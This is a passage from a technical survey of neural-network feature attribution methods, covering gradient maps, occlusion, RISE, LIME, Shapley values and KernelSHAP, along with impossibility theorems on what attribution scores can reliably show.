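The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the plus sign means keeping only positive values. The method then multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does, and takes the row for the token that the classifier uses for its answer. A head that attends strongly to something irrelevant to the class gets little weight, because the gradient there is small. The three researchers reported that the resulting map differs between classes and outperforms earlier methods on image and text transformers. Later in 2021 they published a simpler version that uses the attention weights in place of R.

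For images, the map has one score per patch, so it is coarse for the same reason as Grad-CAM's. Like Grad-CAM's, it also discards negative evidence, and its scores do not add up to the logit. Saturation can affect it too, because it depends on gradients.

### Extensions to large language models

A classifier makes one prediction, but a language model makes a separate prediction for each token it writes, and each prediction has its own attribution. The result is a table with one row for every generated token and one column for every token before it. Each input token is a vector of many numbers, so software usually combines the scores for those numbers into one score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues had already computed attributions for each output token of a translation system in 2017, and found that the German "und" was attributed mostly to the English "and". That network was so nonlinear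 that they needed gradients at 100 to 1,000 points on the line between the baseline and the input. At 100 points per token, explaining an answer of 300 tokens takes 30,000 gradient computations, which is a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights. Bau recommends Inseq, a software library that applies attribution methods to text-generating models.

Raw attention has become less useful as models have grown. Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that large language models put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text even when those tokens carry little meaning, so an attention map highlights the start of the prompt whatever the question is.

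Much of the newer work builds on LRP because it needs only one backward pass per explained token. The older rules did not fit transformers, whose attention step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The same kind of operation made DeepLIFT fail in networks with gates. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for the softmax and for these products, splitting each product's relevance equally between its two factors. They applied it to models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. In 2025 Bakish and colleagues pointed out that all such methods ignored positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the text. The relevance that should have gone to a word's position was lost, so the scores did not add up as intended. Their version scores pairs of token and position, and they tested it on LLaMA 3.

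High scores are also harder to interpret when a model generates text. When it generates the last word of a sentence, its input includes the words it has just generated, and these may receive most of the attribution. A user who wants to know which part of the prompt led to a claim may learn only that "Paris" followed from "the capital of France is", a phrase the model generated itself. To trace the claim to the prompt, the user has to attribute those earlier words in turn, and any errors in the scores accumulate.

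## Scores computed by changing the input: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Another way to find out what a prediction depends on is to remove part of the input and see how the model's output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that work this way. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they measure, and how they turn the changes into scores. The last choice alone can change the scores a lot, even for a tiny model.

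Suppose a model recognises dogs from three features: a nose (feature 1), a left eye (feature 2) and a right eye (feature 3). It outputs 1 when a picture shows the nose and at least one eye, and 0 otherwise. For a picture that shows all three, it outputs 1.

### Covering one region at a time

Occlusion removes a single feature and records how far the output falls:

φ_i = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without feature *i*)

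Removing the nose drops the dog model's output from 1 to 0, so the nose scores 1. Removing either eye alone leaves the output at 1, because the other eye is enough, so each eye scores 0.

Zeiler and Fergus used their sliding grey square in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a network recognises an object or its surroundings. They also recorded the most probable class at each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top class changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible. The strongest activation does not always correspond to the most important evidence. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most.

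The user has to choose the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and found 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The size can also change the score a feature gets. A square that covers both of the dog's eyes gives them a score of 1, while a square that covers one eye gives it 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem with text. They tested a procedure that removes words one by one, and it did badly on decision trees because removing a single word often did not change the prediction.

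### Random masks and learned masks

One remedy is to cover many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a grid of 7 × 7 cells and keep or black out each cell with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount, and multiply the image by it. After repeating this for *N* masks M_k, they score each pixel by the average class probability over the masks that left it visible:

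φ_i = 1/(*N* × *p*) × Σ_k *f*(*x* ⊙ M_k) × M_k,i

Here *p* is the average value of the mask, about ½. The grid is coarse because masking each pixel separately would create far too many possible masks, and because tiny scattered changes can greatly alter a network's output for no meaningful reason.

For a photograph of several sheep, a network also gave some probability to "cow", and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training data contained few black sheep, but they did not check.

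In the dog example, RISE gives the nose ¾, because three out of four masks that keep the nose also keep at least one eye. Each eye gets ½. A fourth feature that the model ignored would get ⅜, the average output over all masks. Only the differences between pixels' scores are therefore informative. A RISE score is not a share of the output, and a positive score does not mean that the pixel mattered.

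Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the best mask instead of averaging over random ones. For a given area *a*, say 10% of the image, they look for the region that keeps the class score as high as possible when they blur everything else:

m_a = the mask of area *a* with the highest *f*(m ⊗ *x*)

In this formula, m ⊗ *x* is the image blurred outside the mask. They repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest one that reaches a chosen score, such as the score of the untouched image. The search uses gradients, so it needs access to the network. It is limited to smooth masks because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit quirks of the network. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi rewarded a high score, a small area and a smooth shape together, so its masks depended on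 how the user weighted the three.

The result, called an extremal perturbation, shows which part of the image is enough for a high score. This was often the foreground object or a distinctive part of it, such as a dog's nose. In one case, about 15% of a porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole photograph.

For the dog model, the smallest sufficient region is the nose and one eye. Either eye would work, but the search returns a region with only one of them, so a viewer could easily conclude that the other eye is irrelevant. Fong and colleagues also describe a version that looks for the region whose removal lowers the model's score the most, which here would be the nose alone.

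### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, tests random combinations too, but it fits a simple model to the results:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are "super-pixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the model on them. For images, removal means greying out the patch.
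3. Give each copy *z* a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original: π(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model *g* that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty Ω for complexity:

Σ_z π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

In this formula, *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain in the copy *z*. Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to limit the explanation to *K* parts, often 10. In one test, Google's Inception network ranked "electric guitar" above "acoustic guitar" for a picture of an acoustic guitar. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looked reasonable.

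LIME's coefficients depend heavily on the distance weights. If all eight combinations of the dog's features count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are ¾ for the nose and ¼ for each eye. They add up to 1¼, although the output changed by only 1. As σ shrinks, copies with only one part missing dominate the fit, and the coefficients approach 1, 0 and 0, the same as for occlusion. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's users choose these weights by rule of thumb, with no principle for deciding which choice is right.

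LIME's developers acknowledge two other limits. Some behaviour does not correspond to any set of patches. For example, greying out regions cannot reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their overall sepia tint. A model may also be too irregular near the input for any linear fit to be faithful, although users can measure and report the fit's error.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness directly. They trained text classifiers that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for LIME, but those classifiers were decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, which are much simpler than a deep network.

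### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

To compute Shapley values, imagine that the features arrive one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its score is the average credit over all possible orders. For the dog model there are six:

| Order of arrival | Nose | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose, left eye, right eye | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nose, right eye, left eye | 0 | 0 | 1 |
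| Left eye, nose, right eye | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left eye, right eye, nose | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right eye, nose, left eye | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right eye, left eye, nose | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If *v*(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {i}) − *v*(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S are added before *i*. For the left eye, only S = {nose} gives a nonzero term, and its weight is 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6.

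The occlusion scores of 1, 0 and 0 measure how much the output drops when each feature alone is removed. They are useful to someone who wants to know which single change would reverse the prediction, but a model that ignored the eyes completely would get the same scores. The Shapley values measure how much each feature adds, on average, to whatever features are already present. They show that the model uses the eyes, which occlusion misses. However, the left eye's value of 1/6 does not mean that covering only that eye would lower the output.

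KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, computes Shapley values with a modified version of LIME. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance weights with

π(S) = (*d* − 1) / [(*d* choose |S|) × |S| × (*d* − |S|)]

(*d* choose |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the full set and the empty set, which forces the scores to add up to the whole change in output. For the dog model, the other six sets each have a weight of 1/3. With a score of *a* for the nose and *b* for each eye, the squared errors add up to *a*² + 8*b*². Since *a* + 2*b* must equal 1, this total is smallest when *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/6, as in the table. With more features, the largest weights go to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full.

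### What the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. They are the only way to divide credit that satisfies four axioms, which are completeness and these three conditions:

- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each feature's scores add up too.

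Lundberg and Lee reached the same result from a different set of conditions. The main one, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. This rules out some clearly bad behaviour. They also argued that methods not based on Shapley values must violate either consistency or completeness.

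They also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned $5 for the best result. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while removing one man at a time gives $1, $0 and $0. People's answers (52 for this story and 30 for another) agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find the Shapley rule fair when they understand the game, but it does not establish that SHAP scores are faithful to a network whose workings are unknown.

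*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) questions additivity in particular. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains that additivity is appealing because the scores for a model that averages several others are the average of those models' scores. But Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy. Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as splitting the total equally among all features that ever make a difference. This rule satisfies the other three axioms, but it gives each of the dog's features 1/3, which is a poor explanation.

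The axioms also don't specify what *v*(S) should be. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that, despite the uniqueness theorem, one prediction has many different Shapley values, because researchers use the model and the data in different ways to define the game.

### Three ways to make a feature absent

Most models need a value for every feature, so software has to put something in the gap. There are three common choices:

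| Absent features take | *v*(S) |
|---|---|
| A fixed value, such as black or zero | *f*(x_S, x′_rest) |
| Values from the data, ignoring the features in S | average of *f*(x_S, X_rest) |
| Values from the data that fit the features in S | average of *f*(X), given X_S = x_S |

The second is a plain average over the data and the third is a conditional average. If a loan applicant is 22 and the software has to fill in "years employed", the plain average includes people who have worked for 40 years, while the conditional average excludes them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages match only when the features are independent.

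Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with the data average, which assumes that the features are independent. A further shortcut replaces absent features with their means, which also assumes that the model is linear. KernelSHAP's software therefore estimates a different quantity from the one in its definition.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is actually the right quantity and the definition is wrong. Their example is a model that returns its first input and ignores the second, *f*(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the calculation is as follows:

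| | Data average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(nothing) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *v*(x₁) | 1 | 1 |
| *v*(x₂) | 1/2 | 1 |
| *v*(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 1/4 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to x₂, a feature that the model never uses, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁ and so changes the expected output. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to the game *v* rather than the model *f*, because x₂ does make a difference in the conditional game.

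Janzing and colleagues treat the question as causal. The model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what caused those inputs in the outside world. They argue that to measure an input's effect, one should set that input by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, which is what the data average does. On this view, estimating the conditional average more accurately would make SHAP worse.

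Covert and colleagues disagree, arguing that only the conditional average is consistent with the rules of probability and that it measures how much information each feature carries. Kumar and colleagues describe a practical reason to want the conditional average. A lender's model may never receive an applicant's race but may use neighbourhood as a proxy for it. If an auditor added race to the list of features, it would get credit under the conditional average but none under the data average.

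Both calculations are useful, but only the data average shows which inputs the model relies on. Conditional scores reflect both the model and the correlations in the data, so they are risky as evidence that a model "uses" an input. However, computing the data average requires running the model on combinations of input values unlike anything in the training data.

### Early objections to Shapley values as importance scores

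Kumar and colleagues also found problems that remain after the user has chosen an average, one of which involves duplicate features. Suppose two features matter only in combination, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. Under the conditional average, adding an exact copy of the second feature creates the same game as in the dog example, and the scores become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The first feature now appears more important, and the two copies together get 1/3 instead of ½, even though the predictions have not changed. If the second feature is sensitive and the copy is not, fairness audits of two equivalent models could produce different numbers.

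Multiplication also causes problems. If a model multiplies independent features whose averages are zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores ½. These equal scores don't show that adding 1 to the first input would raise the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second would raise it by 10.

Shapley values can also fail to show people what to change to get a better output, known as recourse, even when a model has only one input. Kumar and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. Because *x* is above average and has a large positive score, increasing it further would seem to help, but the output is already at its maximum, so any change to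 *x* lowers it.

Some replies use causal knowledge. *Asymmetric Shapley values* counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so a feature copied from another gets no credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and accounts for how changing one feature would change others, which separates direct from indirect effects. Both methods need causal knowledge that the model does not contain, and Kumar and colleagues consider the scores' heavy dependence on it a serious limitation.

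Later papers compared Shapley values with logical explanations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It proves that, for yes/no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

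A small example shows how the two notions differ. Take a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and the input (1, 0). The first value guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. But if each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the second gets a Shapley value of −1/8, because learning that it is 0 lowers the expected output when the first is still unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the calculation includes sets of features that it should leave out, and concludes that the approach is "fundamentally flawed". That conclusion goes too far, because −1/8 correctly measures an average effect, though it is misleading for someone who wants to know what determined this particular prediction.

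### Cost, sampling error and patches

All these methods run the model many times. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, about a million subsets for 20 features and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Each subset may need many runs if the software averages over data. Some models allow shortcuts. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the weight times the feature's difference from its mean. For neural networks, Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT's backward pass to approximate the values.

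For other models, the software has to sample. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a single handwritten digit. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Ordinary occlusion takes only 441 runs on an image 224 pixels wide when a 64-pixel square is moved 8 pixels at a time. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by Inception. Fong and colleagues ran 1,600 optimisation steps for each mask.

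Sampling also introduces noise. If the software averages 100 random orders for the dog model, the left eye's score of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.04, and averaging 10,000 orders reduces this to about 0.004. This noise sometimes appears as speckle in the background of RISE's maps. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of its distance weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that random sampling is a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than older sampling methods for the same accuracy. More samples bring each method's scores closer to the values it is meant to estimate, but those values still differ between methods.

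A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so scoring each one separately is rarely practical, and a single pixel seldom matters anyway. Grouping pixels into patches solves both problems. However, a separate algorithm chooses the patches without using the network, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that these super-pixels may not match the regions that mattered. Grouping also changes the scores. If a patch covers both of the dog's eyes, the Shapley values become ½ for the nose and ½ for the eyes, so the nose loses a quarter of its score only because the algorithm divided the image differently.

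## Mathematical limits on what a score can tell

Even when a method computes its scores exactly, with a sensible baseline and no sampling noise, a user still has to draw conclusions about the model from them, such as "raising this feature would raise the output" or "the model ignores this feature". Several proofs establish limits on which of these conclusions are safe. The best known, by Bilodeau and colleagues, covers both Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

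### Different functions with the same score

When a model has only one feature, every complete method gives the same score, which is the output at *x* minus the average output over the baseline.

Let *x* = 0, let the baseline be uniform on [−1, 1], and take the three models *f*(*t*) = *t*, *f*(*t*) = −*t* and *f*(*t*) = 0. Each outputs 0 at *x* and averages 0 over the baseline, so each gets a score of 0. The score therefore can't distinguish the three models, even though a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged.

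Straight lines with different slopes get the same score only at *x* = 0. At *x* = 0.5, the three scores are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which differ and have the right signs. A line's score is its slope times the distance from the baseline's mean to *x*, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the slope.

The problem returns if a function has even one bend. At *x* = 0.5, the functions |*t*|, −|*t*| and 0 again all score 0, because |*t*| averages 0.5 over the baseline and also equals 0.5 at *x*. The four functions in the next table all equal *t* when *t* is between 0 and 1, so they are identical near *x* = 0.5 and differ only below zero.

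| *f*(*t*) for *t* below 0 | Average over the baseline | Score at *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3*t* | −0.5 | 1 |
| *t* | 0 | 0.5 |
| −*t* | 0.5 | 0 |
| −5*t* | 1.5 | −1 |

A user who wants to know what happens when the feature increases from 0.5 to 0.6 should get the same answer in all four cases. Instead, the scores range from positive to zero to negative, because they also depend on inputs far from 0.5.

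Dropping the baseline from the completeness requirement leads to a contradiction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows this with a model that outputs the same nonzero constant *c* for every input. No feature affects the output, so every score should be zero, but completeness without a baseline would require the scores to add up to *c*.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

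Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test, much like a medical test. The user has a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour around *x*, for example whether a small increase in income would raise a loan applicant's score. To answer it, the user applies a rule to the attribution, such as "answer yes if income's attribution is positive". The rule can be as complicated as the user likes and can involve chance.

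Sensitivity and specificity measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule returns yes, across all models for which the correct answer is yes. Specificity is the lowest probability that it returns no, across all models for which the correct answer is no.

Someone who ignored the attribution and flipped a coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem is that no rule based on the attribution can beat this kind of guessing:

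Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

If a rule correctly classifies every "yes" model at least 90% of the time, it correctly classifies at least one "no" model at most 10% of the time. A rule without randomness always misclassifies at least one model.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, its scores are the sums of those functions' scores, and a function of one feature contributes only to that feature's score. People usually present both properties as reasons to trust Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

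The result also rests on two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave one way near *x* and in any chosen way farther away. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not. Second, the question must concern a limited region around *x*, and some of the baseline must lie outside that region. This is usually true, since a black image or a random row of the data is rarely close to the input.

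The proof changes a model far from *x* until its scores match those of a different model:

1. Take any model *f* for which the right answer is no, and any model *g* for which it is yes. On feature *i*, the score of *g* exceeds that of *f* by some amount c_i, which may be negative.
2. For each feature, construct a correction h_i that depends on this feature alone, equals zero near x_i, and averages −c_i over the baseline.
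3. Add the corrections to *f*. By completeness, h_i has a total score of 0 − (−c_i) = c_i, and by linearity all of it goes to feature *i*. The corrected *f* now has exactly the same scores as *g*.
4. The corrected *f* still behaves as before near *x*, so the right answer for it is still no.

Any rule must now answer yes with the same probability for both models, because it receives the same numbers for each. If that probability is *p*, the rule is right about *g* with probability *p* and about the corrected *f* with probability 1 − *p*. Sensitivity is therefore at most *p* and specificity at most 1 − *p*, which gives the bound.

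The argument works for any question about the model's behaviour near *x*. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to algorithmic recourse and to detecting spurious signals, two of the main uses promised for attribution. Increasing a feature with a positive score may not help, and the model may still use a feature whose score is zero. The "Shapley values close to zero" in the lung-cancer study therefore do not establish "no effect".

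### How often the scores mislead

The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. The bent functions from the table give a rough idea of how common they are. If the slope is *a* above zero and *b* below zero, the score at *x* = 0.5 is (*a* + *b*)/4, while the true effect of a small change at *x* depends only on *a*. Suppose *a* and *b* are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. The score then has the wrong sign whenever *b* has the opposite sign to *a* and is larger in size. Each condition has a probability of one half, so the sign is wrong a quarter of the time.

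Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar average-case result. For a simple family of randomly drawn models, the sign is wrong with a probability of at least 0.2858, although the proof requires the baseline to have a mean of zero. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the sign carries information in families like these, but it is far too unreliable to use on a single loan applicant.

The researchers also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then checked how well the scores answered questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing.

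Plain gradients and LIME did better in some of these comparisons. Neither method is complete, so the theorem does not cover them, and both mostly reflect the model's behaviour near *x*. In the table above, the gradient at 0.5 is correctly 1 in every row. For questions about small changes, the axioms that made SHAP and Integrated Gradients look more principled let distant inputs distort the answer. A gradient can still mislead about larger changes, as it does when the output is saturated.

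The image experiments are weaker evidence than the tabular ones because they scored single pixels. Changing one pixel seldom affects a network's decision much, and people almost always use heatmaps to look at regions. The proof also applies to patches, since a patch can be treated as a feature, but the failure rates measured for pixels may not hold for patches.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then test it directly on the model. To find out whether some change within a given range would raise the output enough, one can run the model on random inputs from that range. They found that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods.

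One estimate is that random search needs about 20,000 model evaluations to find an input with a high enough output in an example with ten features. This is optimistic, because it assumes that such inputs span 40% of the range of each feature. A random input then falls in this region with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so roughly 22,000 tries give a 90% chance of at least one hit. But if the peak lies in a corner of the input range, half of the region falls outside the range along every feature. The probability drops to 0.2¹⁰, and a 90% chance of a hit takes about 22 million evaluations.

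So many tests are needed because all ten features can change together. If only one feature can change, five random values give a better than 90% chance in the first case, and eleven do in the second. This is close to ordinary occlusion, but with several replacement values instead of one grey square. Direct testing therefore takes few tests for questions about one feature or one patch, but it quickly becomes impractical for questions about combinations.

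### The reach of the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues posted their paper in December 2022 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. Their theorem shows how little a user can infer from the output of attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers have often described it inaccurately. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that it proves completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

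*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that explain themselves with groups of features, replies more directly. It calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear model to approximate a highly nonlinear one. This is a fair explanation of the problem, but it understates the result. Users were not asking for an approximation of the whole network. Many wanted only the sign of one score, and the scores can fail at this even for functions as simple as |*t*|.

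*Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for separate features fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups. This supports scoring patches instead of pixels, if the groups match how the features work together.

The theorem's most important limit is that it describes the worst case. People don't generally train networks to have particular values at distant inputs in order to make SHAP scores misleading. A user with good evidence that a model is nearly additive, or nearly linear between the baseline and *x*, can safely draw stronger conclusions. But people use post-hoc explanations when they know little about the model, and the attribution itself cannot provide this evidence.

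The theorem also doesn't rule out using a score to answer questions about the baseline. For example, the score exactly answers "How much of the difference between this applicant and the average applicant does the method assign to income?" But few users ask that question, and nothing in a heatmap indicates that this is the question its scores answer.

### Shapley values and irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, by Huang and Marques-Silva, uses logic to show the same weakness in SHAP. Its example is a classifier with three yes/no features, whose output equals the second feature when the first is 1 and the third feature when the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the first two values guarantee an output of 0, and the third makes no difference while the first is 1.

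With every combination of inputs equally likely, the exact Shapley values are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. The third feature gets a nonzero score because the calculation again includes behaviour on other inputs, here those where the first feature is 0 and the third feature decides the output. If a clerk told the applicant that their third answer had counted in their favour, the clerk would be wrong about this decision.

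Huang and Marques-Silva first tested how close the SHAP software comes to exact Shapley values, using small classifiers for which exact calculation is feasible. The software's values essentially never matched the exact ones, and even the order of the features almost never matched. Part of this gap may reflect different definitions of an absent feature, but a user who assumes that the software's ranking is the exact Shapley ranking will still usually be wrong.

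They propose to list every minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and to base the scores on that list, so that irrelevant features always get zero. They admit that this would be difficult to compute for complex models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) continues this line of work with a survey of logic-based methods for ranking features as a replacement for SHAP. These methods give guarantees, but the difficulty of computing them seriously limits their use on the large networks that attribution methods were meant to explain.

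### Changing the logits without changing the predictions

The theorem leaves plain gradients alone, but gradients of logits have a problem of their own. A softmax turns the logits f_1, …, f_C into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function *g*(*x*) to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax by exp(*g*(*x*)), which cancels, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of *g*, and *g* can be any differentiable function.

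Suppose a network gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 0, so the probability of "cat" is 0.88. Suppose we then change the network so that it adds 50 times the brightness of one corner pixel to both logits. If that pixel has a brightness of 1, the logits become 52 and 50, and the probability of "cat" is still 0.88. But the corner pixel's score in the gradient map rises by 50 for both classes, and may well exceed the scores of the pixels that show the cat.

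*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. After such a change, heatmaps computed from the logits were strongly distorted, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The problem also affects methods that use finite differences instead of gradients, such as LRP and DeepLIFT.

Using probabilities avoids this trick, but it brings back the dependence on other classes' scores that Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Explaining the difference between two logits also avoids it, since *g* cancels there too, but this answers a narrower question, such as why the network scores "cat" above "dog".

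Gradients of the loss are also unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave, ε sin(*mx*), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but can change its gradient by up to *m* × ε for each feature. With ε = 0.001 and *m* = 100,000, a negligible change in the loss can shift a gradient by 100. They also point out that the loss and its gradient are both close to zero when a network is very confident, so even a little noise from training can dominate the attribution map.

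This does not mean that ordinary training produces such a *g*. If it did, gradient maps would look like nonsense, but they often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation based on reading a classifier's logits as log probability densities over images, up to a constant. The gradient of the "cat" logit then points towards images that are more typical of cats, according to a model of cat images that the classifier contains by accident. If this model resembles the real distribution of images, the maps will look sensible, whether or not they show what separates cats from dogs.

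They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network. One version had an extra training term that made the accidental density match the data better, a second had a term that made it match worse, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images from each network by following its gradients and asked a separate classifier to recognise them:

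| Network | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Worse density match | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Better density match | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Networks with a better density match or the gradient penalty had cleaner maps, which were also better at picking out pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy. These maps even explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. A map's success on this test may therefore depend more on the pictures than on the network under study.

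The evidence for the density explanation is less clear. The gradient penalty was not designed to improve the density, yet networks trained with it did best at generating images, so smoother gradients might account for much of the effect. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training should match the density. They advise against tools based on logit gradients or, failing that, recommend using them only on networks trained in one of the two better ways.

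### Recourse and stability

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models, no attribution method can both point applicants in a useful direction and give nearly identical applicants nearly identical advice. Applicants need the first if they want to change a decision, and the second seems fair.

Their definition of recourse is lenient. A person can change their features by at most a distance δ and wants an improvement of at least τ. If any reachable change achieves this, the attribution must point towards one such change, but it can be any of them, and the attribution can have any nonzero length. If no reachable change is good enough, the attribution can be anything. Stability means that the attribution is a continuous function of the input, so it never jumps.

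The conflict appears even for *f*(*x*) = *x*². Suppose a person can move by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 changes the output by (*x* + 1)² − *x*² = 2*x* + 1, which is enough whenever *x* ≥ −0.25. By symmetry, moving left is enough whenever *x* ≤ 0.25, so everyone has at least one option. Only moving left works when *x* < −0.25, so the attribution must be negative there. Only moving right works when *x* > 0.25, so it must be positive there. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, at a point where the person could improve by moving either way but the attribution indicates neither direction.

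The full theorem extends this to any number of features and to almost any measure of improvement that depends only on the model's outputs. For each such measure, there is a continuous model on which every attribution method fails.

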